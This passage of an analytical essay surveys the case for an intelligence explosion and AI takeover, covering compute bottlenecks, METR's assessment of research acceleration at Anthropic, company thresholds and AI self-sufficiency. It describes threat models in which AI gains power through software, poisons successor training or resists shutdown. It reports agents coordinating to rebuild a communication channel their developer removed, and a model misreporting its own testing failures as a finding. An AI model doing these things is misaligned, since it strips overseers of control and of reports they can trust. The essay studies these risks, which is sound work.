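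Thorstad's other complaint is about the burden of proof. The philosopher David Chalmers based his 2010 version of the argument on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person, could help to invent the computer, while the average person could invent hardly anything of the kind. Thorstad replies that this shows at most that the thesis held at one point, but the argument works only if it continues to hold as intelligence keeps increasing. He also accuses Bostrom of assuming that a roughly constant design effort had kept computers doubling in capacity, when the effort had grown enormously.

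Bales and colleagues agree that the thesis needs more evidence, but they think Thorstad asks for too much. They argue that the thesis has to hold only for enough steps to take AI far past human ability, and that each step could take years of trial and error. Thorstad seems right about Chalmers and Bostrom, who offered little evidence about growth rates. Most of the estimates of r are newer than the work he criticises, and they give both sides better evidence to debate.

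### Limits set by computing power

AIs that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. If the supply of chips stays fixed, a million extra AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this in two ways and got opposite answers. In their basic model, thought and computing power replace each other easily, so computing power need not limit the loop. Their other model assumes that researchers have to run experiments close to the size of the largest AI systems, and it finds that thought can hardly replace computing power at all. Ho and Whitfill tried an assumption between these two, which cut all their estimates of r to about a third and left every one below 1.

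Josephson found in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. This is another reason to be pessimistic about small experiments.

People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that AI researchers would choose better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. But this reduction doesn't help if useful experiments have to keep pace with the largest training runs, which become more ambitious with every gain in efficiency.

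Even a firm limit could allow a lot of acceleration. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) considers a version of the objection in which unlimited superintelligent labour speeds up software progress by a factor of only about 30. At that pace, a year's progress would take about 12 days.

The time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor also limits growth. Ord (2026) calls this the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he proves that growth can reach a mathematical singularity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, however large each improvement is. He thinks this is very unlikely, and training a leading model can now take three months or more. He finds it more plausible that progress would accelerate, settle at a fast but steady rate and eventually level off. The argument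 about control can still hold without a literal singularity, if AI gets far enough ahead of people before progress levels off.

### How far past human ability the loop would go

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that positive feedback "does not imply runaway growth". Limits on energy, data or hardware can end the growth early, as can human decisions.

The argument also depends on AI becoming more capable, but in most of these models A measures efficiency, so a rising A means more AI researchers, not necessarily cleverer ones. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change little. For this reason, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses equations that separate gains that get more research out of the same chips from gains that let AI do tasks only people could do before. Leaving out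 capability could also make the usual estimates too low, since one outstanding researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

Thorstad doubts that more computing power produces much more intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in hardware has brought only linear gains in performance. Ord points out that whether the gains are linear depends on the scale used. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating, but their odds of beating a given player have risen exponentially. Because there is no agreed unit of intelligence, it is easier to judge whether an AI is far past human ability at a particular skill than in general.

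Forethought sees no good reason for the limit on AI capabilities to be only slightly above human level, since humans are probably just the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science. But progress could be very uneven. Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and progress may stall where no such check exists. Chan and colleagues suggest that this could give society more time. This is only partly reassuring, because a computer can check programming and hacking, which are the skills an AI system would need to get around its overseers.

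### Whether the systems would have goals of their own

There are at least two ways an AI system can end up with goals its developers did not intend. The developers may reward the wrong thing, as when a system trained to play a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and collect points instead of finishing the race. Or the system may learn a goal that produces the right behavior in training but not elsewhere, as when an agent trained to collect a coin kept going to the coin's old location after it was moved.

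The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a system with the kind of general intelligence that threatens humanity could also reflect on its goals and change foolish ones. Bales and colleagues reply that many intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without changing their goals.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) accepts that AI could automate AI research and that this is the most direct route to an intelligence explosion, but he rejects the picture of one machine rewriting itself in pursuit of its own ends. AI research consists of many different tasks, which separate, narrow AI services could do. One might propose designs while others ran the training or tested the results. A collection of such services doesn't have to behave like a single agent with a single goal, even if every service is superhuman. People could also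 guide and monitor the work from outside the central research loop, so oversight would not have to slow the research down.

Bales and colleagues contrast this with Joe Carlsmith's argument that systems with goals are more useful for complicated work. Developers may therefore build them on purpose, or training may produce them by accident.

The Hugging Face attack supports Carlsmith's view of what companies build, since OpenAI had trained its research model for persistence. It also counts against one of Drexler's hopes, that cooperation between AI systems against people's wishes would be fragile and easy to disrupt. Each agent had a narrow task, much as Drexler recommends, yet the agents worked together and soon replaced the message board that OpenAI had removed. This was hardly a fair test of his design, because the agents shared a software store through which they could communicate, but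 it does show that giving each agent a narrow task is not enough to prevent such cooperation.

Drexler acknowledges that his own approach, AI services, brings "ample risks", including the risk that somebody could use the services to build the dangerous kind of agent.

### Whether they could take power and keep it

Instrumental convergence gives AI systems a reason to seek power, but perhaps a weaker one than Bostrom thought. J. Dmitri Gallow found good support for only some of the supposedly universal subgoals. Peter Salib argues that an AI system might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its successor's goals. That reluctance would offer little protection in a company where people, rather than the AI system, start the next training run.

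An off switch is harder to design than it sounds. Burden and colleagues describe a result by Nate Soares and others about a system that acts to get the highest score it can. If shutdown scores too low, the system will resist it, and if it scores too high, the system will try to make people press the switch. A system that is indifferent between shutting down and continuing to run has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they fail.

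An AI system that wants power may not be able to take it. Bales and colleagues list several ways it might gain power, including new weapons, disinformation and profits from the stock market, and people might also hand it over willingly. But Chan and colleagues note that even AI that is better than humans at everything would have to wait for scientific experiments and for supply chains of specialised materials. Any factory it designed would also still have to be built.

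### Which premises need the physical world

AI systems could take over AI research, speed it up and get well past human ability without controlling anything outside a data centre. People have already built the chips, and r can exceed 1 without robots. If computing power turns out to be the limit, further progress would require new chips, which depend on factories and years of construction. Unintended goals come from training, so AI systems could develop them without controlling anything physical.

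Only the last premise involves both software and physical work. Inside an AI company, having power largely means deciding which programs run, what the safety tests record and how the next model learns. A system that already does the research could gain all of that power through software, and Chan and colleagues worry that it could "poison" the development of its successors. Keeping that power against people who want it back is harder, because people run the power stations, replace broken machines and can cut the cables. An AI system would have to keep enough of them working for it or become self-sufficient.

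## What partial automation does to the pace of AI research

The growth equation behind an intelligence explosion assumes that AI does all of the research, so research effort rises in step with the quality of AI software. At the leading companies in 2026, AI does part of the research, and the work that people still do largely determines how fast the research as a whole can go.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

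Suppose a research project takes a hundred days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part shrinks to nine days. The remaining work still takes ten days, so the project now takes 19 days, which makes it about 5.3 times faster. In general, if AI does a share s of the work k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Making the AI faster helps less and less. If AI did its 90 days of work a hundred times faster, the project would take 10.9 days. Even with an infinitely fast AI, the people's work would still take ten days, so the speed-up cannot exceed 10 for any value of k.

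| Share of the work AI does (s) | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |

Automating all of AI research speeds it up far more than automating nearly all of it. If AI works a thousand times faster than people, automating the last 1% of the work makes research another 11 times faster and removes the limit that human work had placed on its pace.

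The work left to people also comes to take up most of the time. In the example, it took up 10% of the original project, but it takes up 92% once AI does its share a hundred times faster. If AI then took over half of that remaining work, the project would go another 83% faster. At an AI company, the remaining work includes reading results and deciding whether the next training run may start. The more of the research AI does, the more a company gains by cutting out those human checks.

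### Swapping one kind of work for another

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, but researchers can usually change those proportions. If writing code takes almost no time, they may try twenty versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which version to try.

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0.5, for instance, a 10% rise in the relative cost of one input leads people to use about 5% less of it relative to the other. At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed, and above 1 a plentiful input can replace a scarce one altogether. If σ is constant and researchers spend their time wherever it does the most good, the formula becomes

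speed-up = ((1 − s) + s × k^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

Setting σ to 0 gives Amdahl's law again, and as σ approaches 1 the speed-up approaches k^s. The results for an AI that does 90% of the work are:

| Elasticity (σ) | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 28 | 61 | 100 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 63 | 501 | none |

The elasticity hardly matters when AI is ten times faster but matters enormously when it is a thousand times faster. A company can therefore make a lot of progress without noticing a bottleneck that will eventually hold it back.

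These figures already assume that the people whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks, which raises each ceiling by a factor of 1/(1 − s). If AI took over the work of 90 out of 100 researchers, that factor would be 10. If those 90 left instead, the other ten would get no more done than before, every ceiling in the table would be a tenth as high, and at σ = 0 there would be no speed-up at all. The factor of 10 is a best case, because it assumes that the people who move are just as good at their new tasks and don't get in one another's way. A good programmer may be a poor research director, and ten directors may not make decisions ten times as fast as one.

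*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) is the standard economic treatment. It builds on Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Beethoven's day, so live music becomes relatively expensive as factories make other things cheaper. Similarly, AI makes whatever it produces cheap, and those products make up a shrinking share of the economy. Growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In the paper's model, when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, growth can stay bounded even as the share of tasks that machines perform approaches 100%.

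### An economy and a laboratory

An economy-wide singularity would have to get past the slowest essential task in the economy, which could be physical work such as construction or nursing. People who expect loss of control only after such a singularity therefore tend to think it is far off. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers the case where AI and advanced robots can do every human task more cheaply than people can, which is the bottom row of the first table. Without that full automation, the ceilings apply unless σ is at least 1.

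Growth can still be very fast despite bottlenecks. With an extremely fast AI and σ = 0, the pace is 1/(1 − s), so it doubles every time the human share of the work halves. If that share halved every year, the pace would double every year, even though people would always have some work left to do. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews recent models that reach different conclusions. In one, by Jones and Tonetti, slowly improving labour holds back growth even though AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas. In another, a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

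AI research involves far fewer kinds of task than the wider economy, and researchers do most of them on a computer. AI could therefore come to do all of this work while still doing only a modest share of the work elsewhere. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the result a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI improves quickly at optimising algorithms without improving as much at the broader tasks that drive the economy. Economic statistics might show little sign of this acceleration, so anyone relying on them for a warning about loss of control could miss it.

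A narrow acceleration can also be temporary. Suppose training a model requires two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Once that process costs almost nothing, the other accounts for nearly all the cost, and progress slows to the pace at which people can improve it. Some improvements also have a low limit. Code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for these reasons. They think AI will help most where results are easy to check, as when researchers make a finished model cheaper to run, and less with designing new architectures.

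### Where computing power is the limit

Computing power is a harder bottleneck than human labour because researchers can move to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones, while a company that already uses all its chips has none to spare.

Suppose labour and computing power count equally in research, and the supply of chips is fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ), which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 1, making researchers four times as productive doubles the pace of research, and making them a hundred times as productive multiplies it by ten. If σ is 0.5, the same gains multiply the pace by only 1.6 and 1.98, and no amount of extra labour can more than double it. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ support opposite conclusions, so the data do not show which case is closer to the truth.

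Companies also have to divide their chips between running AI researchers and running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 OpenAI announcement that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently thought the extra labour was worth more than the experiments it displaced, which suggests that labour was still scarce there.

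### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best measurement of partial automation's effect so far comes from METR, which worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data, but no payment.

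METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

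The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on how METR analyses the data. Across the alternatives METR tried, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. It is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

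Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With the public models alone, he writes, one could argue that the pace jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise did not change.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would fall to about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

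Progress has sped up before for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, and linked this to reasoning models, which produce readable reasoning. Those models improved two to three times as fast as others. But many of them came out well before October 2025, so METR's baseline already includes part of that gain.

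A large increase in training could also produce a better model without any improvement in research. Mythos made about six months' progress in two months on Anthropic's index. In the spring, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by the AI forecasting writer Benjamin Todd, suggested that this might be a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR, which had several more months of data, is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

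Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, and its analysis of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, though they can dispute the measurement of 1.9.

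METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August, which said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup might plausibly have passed 2. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was technically accurate, but it made Anthropic sound more certain than it was.

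In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had criticised the company's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it, a possibility that became the main question within months.

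### How much faster the researchers work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) reaches this conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* by working backwards from METR's figure. Cotra took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Better models come from better algorithms and larger training runs. If algorithms alone improve faster, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI. Better algorithms require labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about 4 to 9. Cotra raises this estimate to roughly 10, because good ideas get harder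 to find and researchers have been using them up faster.

A tenfold speed-up in this sense is as if everyone at Anthropic did all their work, including thinking, reading and holding meetings, ten times as fast. That is more than having ten times as many researchers.

Anthropic's staff give a similar figure when asked informally, saying its internal models make them about 12 times faster. Todd reports that their earlier answers were much lower. In February, the median researcher said that Claude Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, and the average answer for Mythos was a fourfold increase. An upward trend is plausible, but people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. In an early-2025 trial by METR, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*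 called a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely, and Todd cites an estimate of 1.6 times from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. A speed-up of that size would have raised the overall pace of progress by only about 20%.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to get a more objective answer from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other work is 1, researchers still split their time evenly, and their total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

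This result hardly changes with the elasticity. If σ is 0.5, an eightfold rise in code means AI has made coding 23 times faster and researchers have cut it to 17% of their time, but they are still about 2.7 times as productive. If σ is 0, code could not rise eightfold, because freeing all of the coding time would at most double the other work, which would then need only twice as much code. So if most of the new code is useful, researchers at Anthropic do not face a hard bottleneck between coding and the rest of their job.

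Much of the code may not be useful, however. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI tends to use more lines for the same function, and people ask it for small tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. If AI-written code is one and a half times as long and half of it is of little value, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold, and Kwa's method then gives a speed-up of about 1.6. Kwa considers the objections and settles on about 2.5.

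With Kwa's 2.8 as an input, Cotra's model implies that algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress is 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, noticeably less than METR found. The coding figures stop in June and leave out help with planning or analysis, so the speed-up by October could well be higher. But the public evidence on how researchers work supports a smaller acceleration than the benchmark scores do.

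By Anthropic's own measure, AI was doing 26% of the work with little supervision in August. This also suggests that most of the gain comes from people working with AI rather than from AI working alone. Under Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast AI that did 26% of the work would make the whole at most 1.35 times as fast.

### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

A company can progress twice as fast even if no intelligence explosion is under way. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of models, and when it is below 1, the effects die away. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up.

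Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the same thing in September. They considered a new model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index and makes research x% more productive. Software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold each year recently, so the productivity gain eventually raises efficiency by x% too. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so x has to be at least 15 for the first point to lead to another full point.

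Based on what engineers report, they estimate that the actual value has been about 9 since the launch of coding agents. At that value, one point produces a little under 0.6 of a point in the next round, so the effect fades. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain and that the value has been rising lately. This is another way to ask whether r exceeds 1, using the actual strength of AI's help instead of assuming full automation.

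The estimate came out before METR's assessment, and larger productivity gains would raise it. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that AI's help keeps growing without meeting a bottleneck. METR's findings make this plausible for a year but cannot establish it for longer.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

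Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, whereas a research organisation also has to decide what to study and notice when a result makes no sense. Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Staff graded the results as they would a colleague's work. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

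In the round published in October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that an employee who handed in any of the results would have had to revise it or start again, so the score does not mean that 65% of the work is automated. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

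The next round, in November, tested newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the main findings.

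This fits METR's result better than it may seem to. A model that gets 82% of a task right can save a person hours of work, but someone still has to find and fix the rest. The task gets faster but remains part of the human share, and it can't take less time than the repairs. Once a model can do the task reliably, the person no longer has to be involved and this limit disappears. Epoch has already seen this with basic chart-making, which it dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

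The test is weaker evidence about work inside AI companies. Epoch studies AI from the outside and does not train leading models, and its staff write for readers who expect polished reports. An engineer who wants a training run to go 5% faster may care only whether the code works. The weaknesses that Epoch found would matter most when a company is choosing which experiments to run, and people may remain the bottleneck longest in making those choices.

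### Company thresholds for automated research

The largest AI companies have written policies that define when AI's contribution to research becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. According to Cotra, the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 sets this threshold at the point where Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs.

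The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" level, at which AI is as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Its "Critical" level is fully automated AI research. One sign of that level is that, for several months, a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one level for AI that substantially accelerates progress and another for AI that could do the whole job of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

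In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who had read METR's public assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. Anthropic said in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones.

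Under Anthropic's policy, expecting the speed-up is enough to meet the threshold. A threshold based on expectation gives earlier warning than one that requires proof, but it is harder for outsiders to verify, since they would have to judge a company's private forecasts.

None of the speeds in these policies requires AI to do all the labour. If labour and computing power matter equally, with σ = 1 and a fixed supply of chips, doubling the pace of research takes a fourfold speed-up in labour, and increasing it fivefold takes a 25-fold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, a very fast AI could provide the fourfold speed-up by doing 75% of the labour and the 25-fold speed-up by doing 96%. The fivefold pace that OpenAI treats as a sign of full automation could therefore appear while people still did 4% of the labour, and whether they kept control would depend on which tasks they still did.

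## What AI would need in order to do without people

An AI company that had automated all of its research would still depend on many people it does not employ, such as those who run power stations, repair chipmaking machines and mine the quartz that chips are made from. People who expect humans to lose control only when AI can do "everything" usually have this outside work in mind, but "everything" is too vague to predict when that would happen.

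### Cotra's test

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) offers a more concrete milestone. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips it runs on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. "Indefinitely" means until growth reaches hard physical limits.

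To pass this test, the AI systems would first have to stay switched on by repairing and eventually replacing power plants, buildings and computers as they wear out. Then they would have to multiply, which they could do at first by making their code more efficient so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would need new chips, and therefore new mines, factories and power sources. Over longer periods they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

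Nobody can run this test, so people might not know when AI becomes able to pass it. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most research and there are many robots, but people still do odd tasks throughout the chain. Unless those people stopped working, others would find it hard to tell whether they were indispensable.

Cotra chose self-sufficiency as the milestone because it bears directly on extinction. AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too. Whether AI would need to be self-sufficient to take power is a separate question.

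### Human-level AI and the automation of all jobs

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition concerns ability, but self-sufficiency also depends on where people have put AI to work. Suppose an AI system could run and repair a power station through robots, but the owners still employed people to do it. If everyone died, the AI would have no robots on the site. Cotra doubts that deployment would lag behind ability for long. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she argues that AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own work, and that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would probably delay them by no more than a couple of years.

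Automating every job is a different milestone again, and in most ways a more demanding one. Self-sufficient AI would not need hairdressers or schoolteachers, because there would be nobody left to serve. It could also be very bad at its work. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy has always cut its output by 100%. Tractors make farming far more productive, but without farmers they just sit there. She names three stages beyond this:

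- At adequacy, machines can produce something without people, however little.
- At parity, a sector would lose more from removing its AI than from removing its people.
- At supremacy, output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner only slows a computer down.

To be barely self-sufficient, AI would need, roughly, to do adequate work in the industries that make and power it. Replacing people in every job on merit would require it to outperform them across the whole economy. Someone who thinks loss of control requires "full automation" could mean either level of automation, and the two could be many years apart.

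To do without people, AI would also have to replace its equipment as fast as that equipment fails. If 10% of its chips fail each year and it makes only enough new ones to replace 5%, the AI population will shrink even though chip production continues.

### The chain behind a data centre

Data centres need electricity, and a grid needs constant repair. Crews clear fallen trees, replace transformers and climb poles, often in bad weather and in unpredictable places. Robots already inspect infrastructure in remote areas, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), but finding a broken line is much easier than replacing it. How long a grid could run without people would also depend on its energy source. A coal-fired station stops when its stockpile runs out, while solar panels could keep producing for years if the equipment around them held up.

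Inside a data centre, software does most of the routine management, while technicians swap failed parts and service the cooling. Rivière and Denain found in February 2026 that no robot had attempted the whole of a similar job, connecting the cables inside a cramped computer case. New data centres also need builders. Construction robots mostly handle single steps such as bricklaying or surveying, because building sites keep changing.

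In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra discusses the rest of the chain with Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics for the newsletter Understanding AI. Their main example is chip plants. Lee assumes that machines already do most of the routine work in these plants. The plants still need people to deal with breakdowns, sometimes at night, and thousands of specialists who know which settings a particular machine needs. The machines come from other factories. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the equipment that prints the finest patterns on chips, and it relies on its own specialised suppliers and engineers.

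All of this needs raw materials, including very pure quartz for the silicon, and metals for the wiring. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, Lee says, somebody has to be there to do whatever the machines can't. Goods also have to travel between mines, refineries and factories, and even a self-driving truck may need a person to unload it.

Robots would have to do all of this work, and people still build the robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take around 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

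The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, pointed out that it is hard to say where the chain ends, because each factory needs parts from many others. Machines would not need some parts of today's economy, such as food production and hospitals. Cotra guessed that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. Cotra would like someone to map the chain properly and track how that number changes, which would be more useful than their guesses.

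### Two forecasts

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

These numbers overstate how much Cotra and Lee disagree about AI's intelligence. According to Cotra, Lee wrote that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. He doubts, however, that it would have enough physical bodies to use them. Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate physical work and software together while AI becomes much more intelligent. In her later post, she expects automated research to produce systems that can learn mining or electrical engineering from far less data than today's models need.

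Lee's scepticism comes from watching simpler machines spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from a company called Starship were delivering lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee says he could not tell exactly why, but he suspects that maintenance and thin profit margins held them back.

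### Robot hands

Lee thinks current humanoid robots are far worse than people at handling objects. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Collier mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots may not yet have the sensors to collect the data needed to learn such skills. The usual reply is that robots can use other senses, much as self-driving cars use lidar (laser distance measurement) to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

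Cotra thinks robots are probably limited more by their software than by their bodies. If she is right, better software could make existing robots useful very quickly, whereas better hands would require new designs and new factories.

Tests from autumn 2026 give her some support. The robotics company XDOF has language models operate a real two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in 41.2% two months later. The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, a task that models had failed in all 143 earlier attempts. The benchmark was the same, so most of the improvement presumably came from the model rather than from better robot hands.

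Even so, more than half of the attempts failed, and the hands could have caused some of those failures. The question may matter less than it seems, because Lee himself says that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for instance with bigger knobs.

### Durability and numbers

Lee is more worried about wear and repair. A prototype humanoid might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a first capable prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair.

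Cotra asked whether production figures could settle the question of when AI could do without people. If robots were good enough and factories doubled their output every year from, say, 10,000 humanoids in year 0, people could extend the trend to estimate when there would be enough robots.

| Year | Built that year | Total built | Working at year's end if each lasts one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
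| 4 | 160,000 | 310,000 | 160,000 |
| 8 | 2.6 million | 5.1 million | 2.6 million |
| 12 | 41 million | 82 million | 41 million |
| 13 | 82 million | 164 million | 82 million |
| 14 | 164 million | 328 million | 164 million |

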